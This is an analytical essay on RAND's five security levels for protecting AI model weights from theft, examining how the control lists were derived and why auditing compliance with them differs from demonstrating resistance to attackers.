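# Security Controls and Resistance to Attackers in RAND's Security Levels for AI Model Weights

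## Model weights, attackers and the five security levels

RAND's security levels for AI model weights are five grades of protection, numbered SL1 to SL5, for the files that hold a trained AI model. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in California, proposed them in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and five co-authors. A system at each level should withstand a particular class of attacker, from amateurs at SL1 to the most capable states at SL5. RAND also lists security measures for each level, such as keeping the weights only on servers or requiring two people to approve a change to sensitive code. Security specialists call these measures controls. A control can be technical, physical or organisational, and it can prevent, detect or limit an attack.

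RAND wanted to give people outside AI companies a common way to judge how much safety a given set of measures provides. They lacked one when developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish policies that tie a model's abilities to the protections it needs.

SL3 is the level for defending against organised cybercrime and insiders. Suppose an auditor confirms that a developer has every control on the SL3 list. Can the auditor then conclude that a crime syndicate or a disgruntled employee would fail to steal the weights?

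Auditing usually has a narrower purpose. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and health care. They describe compliance verification as assessing whether an organisation meets set requirements. The strictest regime they sketch for AI lists audits and government penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) as separate items. An auditor can report whether a developer meets the listed requirements, but needs further premises to judge whether an attacker could steal the weights.

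### What weights are, and why nobody can undo their theft

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They encode what the model can do, and for the most capable models they take up terabytes of storage. Almost all of a developer's spending goes into producing them. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, excluding data and research. Using the finished weights costs far less. RAND estimated in 2024 that it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A thief would also need the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, but RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might infer it from the weights.

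When customers use a model over the internet, its developer can monitor their queries, block some of them and close accounts. The developer has no such control over a thief who runs a stolen copy of the weights on his own computers. The refusals that developers train into a model also offer little protection, because further training can remove them, as Nevo explained in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*.

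The theft also can't be undone. A company can cancel a stolen password, but a copied set of weights keeps working whatever the company does. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the leading models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French developer Mistral in early 2024. Legal demands to take copies down have some force when they can be sent to a data centre operator. NTIA, the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications policy, observed that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. But such demands would achieve little against a foreign intelligence service with its own machines. The risk of misuse also remains as the model ages because, as Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris, a model able to help someone do something terrible can still do so after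 its developer has released a better one.

RAND's security levels cover only theft, copying and mimicry of model weights. They do not cover tampering with a model, misuse through the developer's own service, or models whose weights the developer has published.

### Five classes of attack and five levels

RAND grades attackers by operational capacity, in five classes from OC1 to OC5. The classes apply to individual operations, each with its own staff, skill, time, money and starting access, so one government may appear in two classes. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers only the handful of operations that the most capable states give the highest priority.

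The table lists each class beside its level. The words in quotation marks are RAND's. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprinted both sets of definitions unchanged when it extended the scheme from weights to research secrets.

| Class | An operation roughly comparable to, or less capable than | Level | What a system at that level does |
|---|---|---|---|
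| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise; several days; up to $1,000; no existing infrastructure or access | SL1 | "can likely thwart" amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional; several weeks; up to $10,000; personal attack infrastructure, no access | SL2 | "can likely thwart most" professional opportunistic efforts |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals; several months; up to $1 million; major attack infrastructure, no access. Also insiders, with far fewer resources but significant access | SL3 | "can likely thwart" cybercrime syndicates or insider threats |
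| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence; a year; up to $10 million; vast infrastructure and state resources | SL4 | "can likely thwart most" standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge; years; up to $1 billion; state infrastructure and access built over decades | SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the operations that the most capable states rank highest |

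The classes are cumulative, so an OC4 operation can do whatever an OC3 operation can. They are also unevenly spaced points on a continuum. The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. The scale has no level between SL2 and SL3, so it doesn't show whether a developer that falls a little short of SL3 is well above SL2.

OC3, the class our auditor has to deal with, is unusual because it combines two very different kinds of attacker. One is a team of ten outside professionals with a million dollars, and the other is an insider, such as a senior researcher, with almost no budget and a legitimate login. RAND grouped them because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, but it concedes that the measures overlap only in part. The SL3 list combines both sets of measures. An auditor's statement about SL3 therefore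 contains two claims, one about outsiders and one about insiders, and evidence for one may do little to support the other.

### Resistance is a likelihood

None of the five levels guarantees that an attack will fail. Even a system that meets SL3 only "can likely thwart" OC3 operations, so an auditor could say at most that a syndicate would probably fail. The definitions of SL2, SL4 and SL5 cover only "most" operations in the relevant class, which implies that some will succeed. The SL5 definition is weaker still, because it requires only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to provide this protection. RAND attaches no percentage to any of these phrases.

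From here on, "resistance" means the likelihood that a whole system defeats an operation by a stated class of attacker, such as OC2 or OC3. A system's resistance to a single operation differs from its likelihood of defeating every operation in a year. If a system had a 95 per cent chance of defeating each of ten independent operations, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of defeating all ten.

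Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris a similar calculation for insiders. If 50 employees can read the weights, and the head of the company is 98 per cent confident that any given one of them won't leak the weights, the chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent. The calculation assumes that the employees act independently, and Nevo doubted that any chief executive knows 50 people well enough to trust them even that far. Still, it shows how a system can have poor resistance as a whole even when each part looks sound.

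### A level and its list

RAND defines each security level by the class of operations that a system at that level can defeat. The benchmark for a level lists the concrete measures that RAND estimates are the minimum for such a system. Because the levels and the lists share names, "this company has SL3" can mean either that the company could probably stop an OC3 operation from stealing its weights or that it has implemented everything in the SL3 table. An auditor has to judge whether a company that has implemented the measures would also have that protection.

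A few entries give the flavour of the lists:

- At SL2, the weights sit exclusively on servers and never on local devices such as laptops.
- At SL3, authorised users work with the weights only through an interface that makes copying them harder, so that nobody has plain read access.
- At SL4, hardware limits the rate at which data can leave the place where the weights are stored.
- At SL5, the weights are stored on a completely isolated network.

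Each list includes all the earlier ones. The number of independent security layers also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each of these layers should hold even if every other layer has failed. AI developers can lack even the most basic of these measures. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers at AI developers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops.

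The outcome and the list can come apart in either direction. A developer may reach the outcome by other means, and RAND allows for this, noting that the best arrangement for a given organisation may differ from the benchmark. It is the opposite case that matters to the auditor. A developer might have every listed measure and a forgotten second copy of the weights on a poorly guarded machine, and the thief would take the second copy. (Strictly, an SL3 auditor should have caught this, since the list forbids stray copies. But the auditor confirms that a rule and a search procedure exist, and the copy is what the search missed.)

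Later work also treats the outcomes and the measures as separable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the wording of the five outcomes but wrote new measures, because research secrets are found in conversations and notebooks as well as on servers. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets requirements for AI data centres, offers a rival to RAND's SL5 list for the same kind of asset. Its summary describes SL5 as a posture that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations. This wording omits RAND's "be claimed to" and "most", which removes much of the hedge.

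An auditor can count or tick off some items in the lists, but others depend on outcomes. At SL3, for example, RAND allows at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights under an output limit, at most 50 to have direct access on an isolated network, and at most 20 to make copies. SL3 also calls for "effective honeypots", which are decoys that lure intruders into revealing themselves, but checking that a decoy is there doesn't show that it is effective. Another SL3 item requires an elite outside team to attack the system as an adversary would. An auditor can verify that the team came, had funding and saw the code, but what the team managed to steal is a separate fact and is more relevant to whether the system resists attackers.

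### Four claims between the list and the attacker

To conclude from a completed list of SL3 controls that a system can resist crime syndicates and insiders, an auditor needs to establish four claims: that each control exists, that it works over time, that the controls together stop the attack, and that the attacker still matches the one RAND assumed. The SL3 rule against read access shows how much it takes to establish each claim.

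Control presence means that the developer has put a control in place. Here, it means that every copy of the weights, including those used for research, can be accessed only through an approved interface. Even this requirement is demanding. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings, break the rule by giving users full access to the weights. An auditor who inspects only the main production system therefore cannot confirm that the control is present.

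In auditing, operating effectiveness means that a control worked as designed throughout a stated period. A control can be in place on the day of an inspection and still fail in the months before or after. For example, RAND requires two people to approve any change to the code that guards the weights, and says nobody should be able to bypass them, for instance with a "force submit" button or by opening the files directly. If an engineer used such a button once to fix an outage, the approval rule would still be in the policy and the software, but it would have failed for that change, and one unapproved change may be enough for an attacker.

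Another gap is whether the controls together can resist an attack. RAND describes 38 attack vectors, which are distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories that range from stolen passwords through bribery to armed break-in. It based its list of controls on these vectors and on expert advice. *Securing AI Model Weights* warns that weakness against just one vector is in most cases enough to compromise an organisation's security. Strength elsewhere does not make up for it, since even a perfect interface to the weights won't stop a guard from letting a stranger into the data centre. Attackers also combine vectors. Resistance is therefore a property of the whole system, and confirming each control separately does not show how the controls behave together when someone is working against all of them. This is the largest of the gaps, because an auditor could confirm that every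 control is present and effective without examining how they work together at all.

OC3 stands for what ten professionals could do with several months and a million dollars. RAND's experts estimated this in 2024, based on what was feasible then, and warned that feasibility might change substantially for some attack vectors. There is reason to think that it has. IFP, a think tank in Washington, expects AI models to strengthen attackers with few resources. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, Barry (2026) analysed an incident involving a kind of cyberattack that he judged the leading models capable of executing. A developer may therefore maintain every SL3 control while the same ten people, on the same budget, become able to do things that RAND's experts had thought only states could do.

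## How RAND derived its lists of controls and what it says they show

RAND based its lists of controls on expert judgement about attacks. It interviewed security specialists, catalogued ways of stealing weights, estimated which classes of attacker could use each one, and assigned protective measures to the five levels. The estimates describe attacks on an ordinary company with basic defences. RAND did not estimate how often the same attacks would succeed against a company that had implemented the SL3 or SL4 list. An auditor would need that estimate to judge from a completed list how well a company would resist attack.

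### The experts

RAND interviewed 32 experts, though its concluding chapter gives the number as 31. Fourteen held senior posts at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. Another four had worked at such companies before becoming independent, so more than half of the group had worked at the kind of organisation that would have to follow the lists. The rest were six government specialists in national security, six prominent figures from the wider security industry and two experts on insider threats.

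In open-ended interviews, the researchers asked experts which attacks AI companies should prepare for, which attacks the companies underrated, and which security measures deserved priority. They asked the experts to set priorities by weighing the security benefit against the cost and lost productivity, so the lists probably already contain some compromises between security and convenience. In later rounds, the researchers sent out drafts, and the experts could correct scores, add or remove measures, or move a measure to another level. RAND also collected measures from government guidance, security reports and academic papers, but it describes the interviews as a primary source for the benchmarks.

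### Choosing the attack vectors

To compile its catalogue of attack vectors, RAND looked for evidence that someone had used each technique successfully against a real system. If it found none, it could still include the technique if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely to work. Several attacks specific to AI qualified this way. For a few advanced techniques used by states, RAND relied on several experts' testimony that such attacks had happened without becoming public.

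Of the nine categories in the finished catalogue, four cover conventional hacking:

- running unauthorised code;
- compromising existing credentials, such as passwords;
- undermining the system that controls access;
- bypassing the main security system altogether, for example by finding a less secure copy of the data.

The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual routes into data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical access, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion.

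RAND supports its catalogue of attack vectors with hundreds of real cases, but assumes that the catalogue is incomplete. Many of the national security experts told the researchers that the vast majority of attacks they knew of from well-resourced states had never become public. Measures chosen to counter known vectors can protect against unknown ones only indirectly, through general precautions such as fewer points of entry and several independent layers of defence.

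### Scoring each vector

For every vector, RAND gave each of the five classes of attacker a score from 1 to 5. Each score stands for a range of probabilities that one operation succeeds:

- 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent;
- 2 means 20 to 40 per cent;
- 3 means 40 to 60 per cent;
- 4 means 60 to 80 per cent;
- 5 means more than 80 per cent.

The experts first gave estimates, then commented on draft scores, then debated them in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and the researchers encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were mistaken. Some gave ranges or verbal comments instead of numbers. RAND therefore calls the published scores a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average. The researchers overruled experts only where the evidence contradicted them, as when an expert called an attack infeasible for a class of attackers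 that had already carried it out several times.

To place a measure that counters a particular vector, RAND found the lowest class of attacker that scored above 1 on that vector and put the measure in the security level with the same number. The table shows this rule applied to seven of the 38 vectors.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Level at which measures enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
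| Social engineering (tricking staff, for example with fake emails) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Digital access to air-gapped networks (networks cut off from all others) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | SL3 |
| Candidate placement (getting an agent hired) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
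| Side-channel attacks (reading secrets from leaked signals, such as radio emissions) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

### Following bribery through the method

RAND's category of "bribes and cooperation" includes paying an employee, persuading one to do a favour, and working with someone who already has a grudge or a cause. RAND cites Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside American intelligence for well over a decade because she opposed US policy in Central America. It also explains that the technique is easier than many people assume because the recruiter can pose as anyone. For example, a recruiter might tell a story about transparency to an employee who wants AI companies to be more transparent, and the employee might never learn who the recruiter really is.

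The experts gave amateurs and lone professionals (OC1 and OC2) a score of 1 for bribery. OC3 scored 4, which means a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success. Since OC3 is the lowest class that scored above 1, measures against bribery first appear at SL3. SL3 requires the developer to run background checks on all employees and to screen anyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems every six months. The developer must also train staff to report suspicious behaviour. The SL2 list contains no such programme, and RAND warns that insiders are among the biggest risks for a system at SL2.

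The rule determines the level at which protection against bribery begins, but not how much protection is enough. SL4 adds a stricter programme for people with direct access to the weights, modelled on the one the United States uses for staff who handle nuclear weapons. OC3 and OC4 have the same score for bribery, so the experts couldn't use the scores to decide that SL3 needs only the lighter programme and had to settle that in discussion. RAND describes the final lists as the product of engagement with feedback "rather than a strict formulaic process". The discussions also covered matters that scores for single vectors leave out, such as how measures interact and how attackers combine vectors.

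Zero-days are another example. OC2 scores 2, so under the rule SL2 should include some protection, and the SL2 list does include rewards for outsiders who report flaws. But the independent security layers that RAND recommends for making a system robust against occasional zero-days don't appear until SL3.

The cut-off also leaves out attacks that could plausibly succeed. A vector with a 15 per cent chance of success scores 1, so the rule requires no measure against it. If ten syndicates each made one independent attempt at those odds, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 80 per cent. Nine of the 38 vectors score 1 for OC3, although RAND writes that eight are usable only by the state-level classes. The nine include candidate placement and getting past physical access controls such as guarded doors. Some SL3 measures may help incidentally, since a background check can expose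 a planted applicant as well as an employee who is open to bribes.

### What a score means

RAND defined the scores in a box headed "Interpreting the Capability Scores" and gave the experts the same definitions. Each score combines the chances that the weakness exists, that the attacker can exploit it, and that the attacker is willing to try given the cost and risk.

The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with only widely available security, equivalent to SL1. A score of 4 for bribery at OC4 therefore means that a state operation would probably succeed at a company without an insider-threat programme. There is no score for bribery at a company that has such a programme.

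An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if other steps must follow. Taking over a random office computer with no useful permissions would not count. A score of 5 may therefore mean an 80 per cent chance of completing one step out of several, so it is not equivalent to an 80 per cent chance of theft.

The score also represents the attacker in the class who is best at that attack vector. This matters most for OC3, which includes both outsiders and insiders. The OC3 score may reflect a crime syndicate's ability on one vector and a disgruntled engineer's on another, so the OC3 column describes a composite attacker who may be more capable than any real one.

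Using the best attacker in each class makes the scores look worse for the defender, while scoring one operation at a time makes them look better. An auditor can't use the scores to work out how likely an attack is to succeed after a developer improves its defences. Suppose that an OC4 operation has a 70 per cent chance of using bribery to get closer to the weights at an average company. After the developer has installed every SL4 measure, that chance could be 5 per cent or 50 per cent, and both figures would be consistent with RAND's table.

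### No score for a finished system, and no test of one

RAND asked the experts to assume that the victim was at SL1, except that where a vector consists of overcoming a specific defence, they were to assume that the defence was in place. Air-gapped networks are the most informative example, because at SL5 the weights sit on a completely isolated network. The experts gave OC5 a score of 4 for digital access to such networks, meaning a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success, and gave OC4 only a 2.

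By the experts' own estimate, even total isolation would probably not keep out a top-priority state operation by itself, so an auditor learns little from confirming one impressive control. That score is for an isolated network at an otherwise average company, and it doesn't show that SL5 fails more often than not. The SL5 list also includes armed guards, frequent inspections of every device and eight independent security layers. Whether SL5 would keep out such an operation depends on how much these other measures add, which no score measures.

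To fill the gap, someone could have built a system to the SL3 list and had a capable team attack it to see how far they got. RAND's method ends with rounds of consultation and includes no such test, and neither the chapter on the security levels nor the detailed lists describe an attack on a system built to a benchmark. A test at SL5 was impossible in 2024, since RAND judged that nobody could yet reach that level and that developers would first have to create several of the measures. A test at SL1 to SL3 would have been expensive but feasible, because those levels consist largely of things that companies could already buy or do. The lists do require developers to have outside teams attack their systems, which may produce this evidence for one company at a time.

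RAND documents the attacks with hundreds of cases, but relies on experts' expectations for the combined effect of the defences.

RAND's confidence in individual measures also varies. It left out some with little evidence behind them, such as pruning a model (removing part of its weights). But it kept honeypots (decoys meant to expose intruders) at SL3, while noting that many experts believe they are ineffective. It describes measures that harden the model itself, such as filters for hostile inputs, as less reliable than most others. At SL4 it recommends occasional tests of employees' integrity, although it is unclear how well such tests predict behaviour. An audit report that only ticks off controls would not show these differences, for example between a honeypot and a hardware limit on outgoing data.

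### RAND's own caveats

RAND warns against reading too much into the lists at several points, and the warnings differ in substance.

The researchers state in both the summary and the introduction that the levels are not meant for use as a standard. Early in Chapter 6, which presents the levels, they also describe the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". They want the lists to inform a security team's decisions, not replace them. A team might therefore have good reason to depart from an item, and an auditor who marks every departure as a failure would be using the list in a way the researchers advised against.

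Later in Chapter 6, RAND calls the listed measures estimated minimum requirements. Because these are estimates, the experts might have set the minimum too low, and even if the minimum is correct, a particular company may need more. RAND expected to have to correct the lists over time.

At the end of the same chapter, RAND calls the levels and benchmarks a rough tool for calibration, that is, for relating the measures a developer implements to the security it can expect. RAND also warns again against offsetting a gap in one area with strength in another. An auditor who reported that a developer had "92 per cent of SL3" would invite this mistake. If the missing 8 per cent included every measure against bribery, the developer would be vulnerable to a syndicate that used bribes.

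The most specific warning is in Appendix B, which gives the full lists. At SL3, RAND refers developers to the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a US Defense Department scheme for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information. The highest level of CMMC requires a formal compliance assessment. RAND borrows the scheme's security measures but says it does not mean to imply any compliance process. Similarly, at SL4 developers should match the controls that the US government requires for its most sensitive unclassified cloud services, and at SL5 those it requires for top-secret facilities, but they need not obtain the certificate or accreditation that goes with them.

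RAND covered compliance separately in the governance study by Mitch and colleagues, which outlines three possible regimes: standards that the government enforces on high-risk developers, a government programme that authorises developers to supply federal agencies, and an industry consortium that certifies its members. It adds self-regulation with closer government help as a fourth option. Whoever runs such a regime would have to decide what a certificate means, because the 2024 lists do not define it.

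RAND does see a link between the lists and resistance. It writes in the report's introduction that the benchmark systems "roughly achieve the security levels", and in the conclusion that developers can use the lists to assess whether they roughly meet a level's threshold. Both claims go beyond calling the measures a minimum. The fairest reading is that RAND's experts expect a company that implements the SL3 list well to come close to SL3. An auditor can cite that expectation, but should describe it as an expert estimate about a typical company, not as a finding about the company under audit.

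### Why failing a list tells an auditor more than passing it

RAND is most definite that the benchmarks can help identify developers whose security "consistently falls short of experts' expectations" for a level, and who may therefore be vulnerable to that level's attackers. It does not claim that a developer who meets every expectation is secure.

If a measure is necessary for stopping OC3 attackers, a developer without it cannot stop them, but a developer with it may still need others, including some that nobody wrote down. For example, a developer that lets researchers copy the weights to their laptops has not reached SL2. Forbidding this removes one easy route to the weights, but an attacker can look for another.

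Even the negative conclusion has limits, since a developer may reach the same goals by other means. The word "consistently" matters because a developer may have a good substitute for one missing item but is unlikely to have substitutes for twenty across several categories. An auditor who finds a gap should therefore ask what the developer does instead, and treat the gap as serious if it does nothing.

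Completing the SL3 list still rules out many common failures, so it is reasonable to trust a developer that has completed it more than one that has completed half. But how much it raises the developer's chance of defeating an OC3 operation depends on how often well-equipped companies are breached anyway, and RAND's method provides no figure for that.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts' level of agreement affects how much an auditor can rely on their expectations. RAND found that they largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but differed over the details of SL3. Some wanted SL3 to be slightly stricter, some wanted it slightly looser, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures.

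At SL4 and SL5, experts disagreed about whether the lists make sense at all. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker, including the most capable states. Others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. SL4 and SL5 waste a great deal of money and researchers' time if the first group is right, and if the second is right, a developer could spend the money and still lose its weights to a determined state. RAND's lists fall between these views, but that isn't evidence that they are correct.

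Experts disagreed about two measures in particular. The first was reducing the number of people with authorised access to the weights. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts this number drastically, for example to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggests that more restrictive interfaces can ease the conflict. The second was limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Some experts called this an extremely useful defence that would hardly disturb legitimate work, while others said it would severely harm that work and wouldn't stop theft either.

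The experts also agreed more on which measures belonged in each list than on which ones mattered most. This makes it hard for an auditor to judge how serious a missing measure is, because one expert might call it trivial and another might call it the most important on the list. But the experts overwhelmingly agreed on two priorities: sound basic infrastructure, which lets a security team see and control what happens on its network, and confidential computing, which uses special hardware to shield data even while a processor works on it. RAND lists confidential computing at SL4 only "when available", because the technology for AI chips was immature in 2024, so a developer could have completed the SL4 list without it.

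Disagreement among the experts also affected the scores. Their opinions were fairly close on conventional hacking and on what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do, but diverged widely on physical break-ins, suppliers, human intelligence and what states can do. RAND published one number for each vector and class without showing the spread, so a 3 could mean that everyone said 3, or that half said 1 and half said 5. The missing spread is a serious problem for an auditor working at SL4, because the experts disagreed about states, but a modest one at SL3, because they mostly agreed about syndicates.

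### The case for lists anyway

RAND wrote lists despite all these reservations, and even though general security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels. The best-known American framework, the Cybersecurity Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lets each organisation define its own requirements, so a hospital and a software company, which face different threats, can spend their money accordingly.

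RAND objects that organisations left to themselves can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what they need to stop the same attacker. These differences matter more when a theft could harm outsiders who had no say in a company's security than when the company risks only its own money, because a single security team with an eccentric view of the threat could put the public at risk.

Standards with a narrower scope tend to be more concrete. RAND cites those for industrial control systems and for encryption hardware, where systems of each kind are similar enough for one set of requirements to fit most of them. Leading AI developers may be similar enough too, since they all store very large files of weights and mostly serve their models over the internet. Concrete guidance was also needed because developers' own safety policies did not yet contain specific plans for security measures.

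RAND acknowledges that both flexible frameworks and prescriptive lists can fail. A company can follow a flexible framework faithfully and remain insecure because the framework lacks specific requirements, while a company working through a prescriptive list can neglect a danger specific to its own systems. RAND placed its benchmarks closer to the prescriptive end but did not make them fully prescriptive.

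The argument is a good one, but it supports using the lists to question developers, which doesn't require the lists to be sufficient. A regulator or customer can use them to ask specific questions, such as how many people can copy the weights and who approves changes to the code that protects them. Without a list, a developer could simply answer that its security was "industry-leading."

### The 2026 report on research secrets

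Brass-Gershovich and colleagues partly fixed the weakest point in the derivation when they extended the scheme to research secrets in July 2026. They consulted 20 experts through a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person and ten remotely, and asked them about defences as well as attacks. The experts judged for each attack vector whether an attacker could carry it out and whether a defender could mitigate it. The researchers then calculated "gap scores", which compare the perceived strength of the attacker with that of the defence, and used them to find levels that were too weak or too strong.

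This improves on the 2024 method, because a gap score at least compares the strength of the defence with that of the attack. But both sides of the comparison are expert opinions, given as yes-or-no answers that the researchers later converted to a five-point scale. The method still doesn't involve attacking a working system.

The experts disagreed less about principle than their predecessors had. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that neither those who wanted strict measures nor those who stressed the cost generally denied the other side's concern. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth it for a given company. Opinion on physical security split by profession. Some experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, whereas most of those from intelligence considered them essential against states.

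The two reports make similar claims about what a list shows. Like the earlier researchers, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the benchmarks as estimated minimum requirements, deny that they form a complete standard or compliance regime, and say that a benchmark can help to show when a developer falls short. They call their framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive", whereas the earlier researchers leaned towards prescription. In the online summary, they instead call it "conditional", meaning that if a company wants to protect a certain secret from a certain class of attacker, the framework describes the security the company would likely need.

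In one sentence of the methods chapter, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make a stronger claim, defining the levels as bundles of measures "sufficient to mitigate threats" from the corresponding attackers. "Mitigate" can simply mean "reduce", but "sufficient" is a stronger claim than "minimum", and a developer that had completed a list would naturally prefer to quote it. The 2024 report also combines the two claims, describing minimum requirements that "roughly achieve" the levels. Since neither team tested a system built to its lists, the evidence in both reports supports the more modest wording.

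## What an audit of controls establishes

SL3 requires two people to approve changes to sensitive code. An auditor checking a control like this can ask whether its design suits its purpose, whether it is in place on the day of the visit, whether it worked throughout the past year, and whether it would stop someone trying to get round it. Auditors have well-developed methods for answering the first three questions but much less to offer on the fourth, even though SL3 is defined by the attackers a system can defeat.

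### SOC 2 reports

Many American companies show customers a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report as evidence of their security. Accountants write these reports under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type 1 report gives the accountant's opinion, as of a stated date, on whether the company has described its system fairly and designed its controls suitably. A Type 2 report also gives an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively over a stated period.

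*Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to Blanco-Best's written statement to the US Department of Labor, describes the contents of a Type 2 report. The company describes its system, and its managers assert in writing that the controls were well designed and worked. The auditor gives an opinion on those assertions and lists the tests and their results.

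The auditor measures the controls against the company's own "service commitments and system requirements", using the AICPA's general criteria for matters such as security and confidentiality. If a developer has promised its customers that only authorised staff can reach the weights, it could receive a favourable opinion without anyone considering what an OC3 operation, with ten professionals and a million dollars, could do. If it had promised to withstand such operations, the auditor would have to judge whether the controls could achieve that, and records of past approvals would not be enough.

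A SOC 2 report is also not a certification, as the AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, has explained in a podcast. KPMG, an accounting firm, says the examination highlights deviations from the way the company designed and implemented its controls. A customer who asks only whether a developer "has SOC 2" will not learn of those deviations.

### Examine, interview and test

NIST's SP 800-53A gives more detailed instructions, and its aim is broader than that of a SOC 2 examination. NIST (2022) presented the current edition as a way to verify that controls exist, meet their stated objectives and achieve the desired security outcomes.

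Ross and Pillitteri (2025), in *Assessing Enhanced Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*, adapted these procedures for organisations outside government that hold sensitive federal information. They published a draft in September 2025, and NIST (2026) released the final version the following May. The draft gives assessors three methods:

- Examine: review or inspect things such as policies, design documents and system settings.
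- Interview: talk to the people who run or use the controls.
- Test: exercise a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and compare what it does with what it should do.

Testing gives the most direct evidence of how a control behaves, because documents and staff can only describe it. But a test covers only the conditions the assessor chooses, and an attacker looks for conditions that nobody thought to specify.

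Assessors also have a lot of freedom in how much they do. Ross and Pillitteri set no expected number of methods, and they allow organisations to assess themselves. At the basic level of coverage, NIST asks for a representative sample of the items under assessment. Two developers could therefore both report an assessment under NIST procedures even if one had read its own policies and the other had let outsiders test every mechanism. A reader needs to know who did the assessment and which methods they used.

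Assessors find each requirement either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". They can assemble these findings into an assurance case, a body of evidence organised into an argument that some claim about a system is true. Ross and Pillitteri explain that the claim in this procedure is "compliance" with the requirements, which is not a claim about attackers.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Assessing security requirements for specified information* ties controls more closely to attackers. It gives the overall objective as ensuring that controls are robust and broad enough to address the threat actors the organisation has identified. That objective gives an assessor reason to ask which attacker a control was built to stop, but the assessor still needs evidence of how well the control works against that attacker.

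### Two-person approval, from the policy to the attacker

RAND's two-person rule covers any update to sensitive code, meaning code that can access the weights and any code or configuration files that affect the system's security.

To judge the design, an auditor would ask for the policy, the design documents and the list of changes that need two approvals. In Ross and Pillitteri's procedure for "dual authorization", NIST's name for this control, the assessor first determines whether the organisation has defined which actions need two people, and then whether the system enforces the rule for those actions. The organisation draws up the list itself, so the system could enforce the rule for every listed action without covering changes to the file that determines who can read the weights. To apply RAND's definition, an auditor would have to check the list for omissions.

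The auditor would also need to find out whether the author of a change counts as one of the two people required, because RAND's wording allows either reading. A dishonest engineer needs only one careless or corrupt colleague if the author counts, and two if not. NIST's guidance, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, calls for two qualified people who can tell whether a change is correct, and suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. A developer could satisfy the SL3 wording even if the same two friends approved each other's work for years.

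To confirm that the rule is in place, the auditor could inspect the settings of the system that stores the code, interview an administrator, and try to submit a change with only one approval. If the system rejects the change, the rule works for that account, in that code store, on that day. RAND warns of three ways round it, and each calls for different evidence:

- A "force submit" feature should appear in the settings, and the auditor can list the people allowed to use it.
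- Direct access to the files bypasses the approval tool altogether, so the auditor has to check permissions on the servers where the files sit.
- Existing flaws in the software may also allow a bypass. No policy or settings page lists flaws that nobody has found, so someone has to go looking for them, which is work for penetration testers.

To establish operating effectiveness, the auditor needs records for the whole period, including any emergency overrides and any changes to the approval settings themselves. An administrator could switch the rule off on Friday night and on again on Monday morning, and the settings page would look perfect on Tuesday. The SL2 list helps here, because it requires developers to log all sensitive interactions in a system that lets nobody edit past entries. But even a complete log has limits. It can show that a colleague approved a 900-line change, but not that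 he read it. (If he approved it after 40 seconds, the auditor might want a word with him.)

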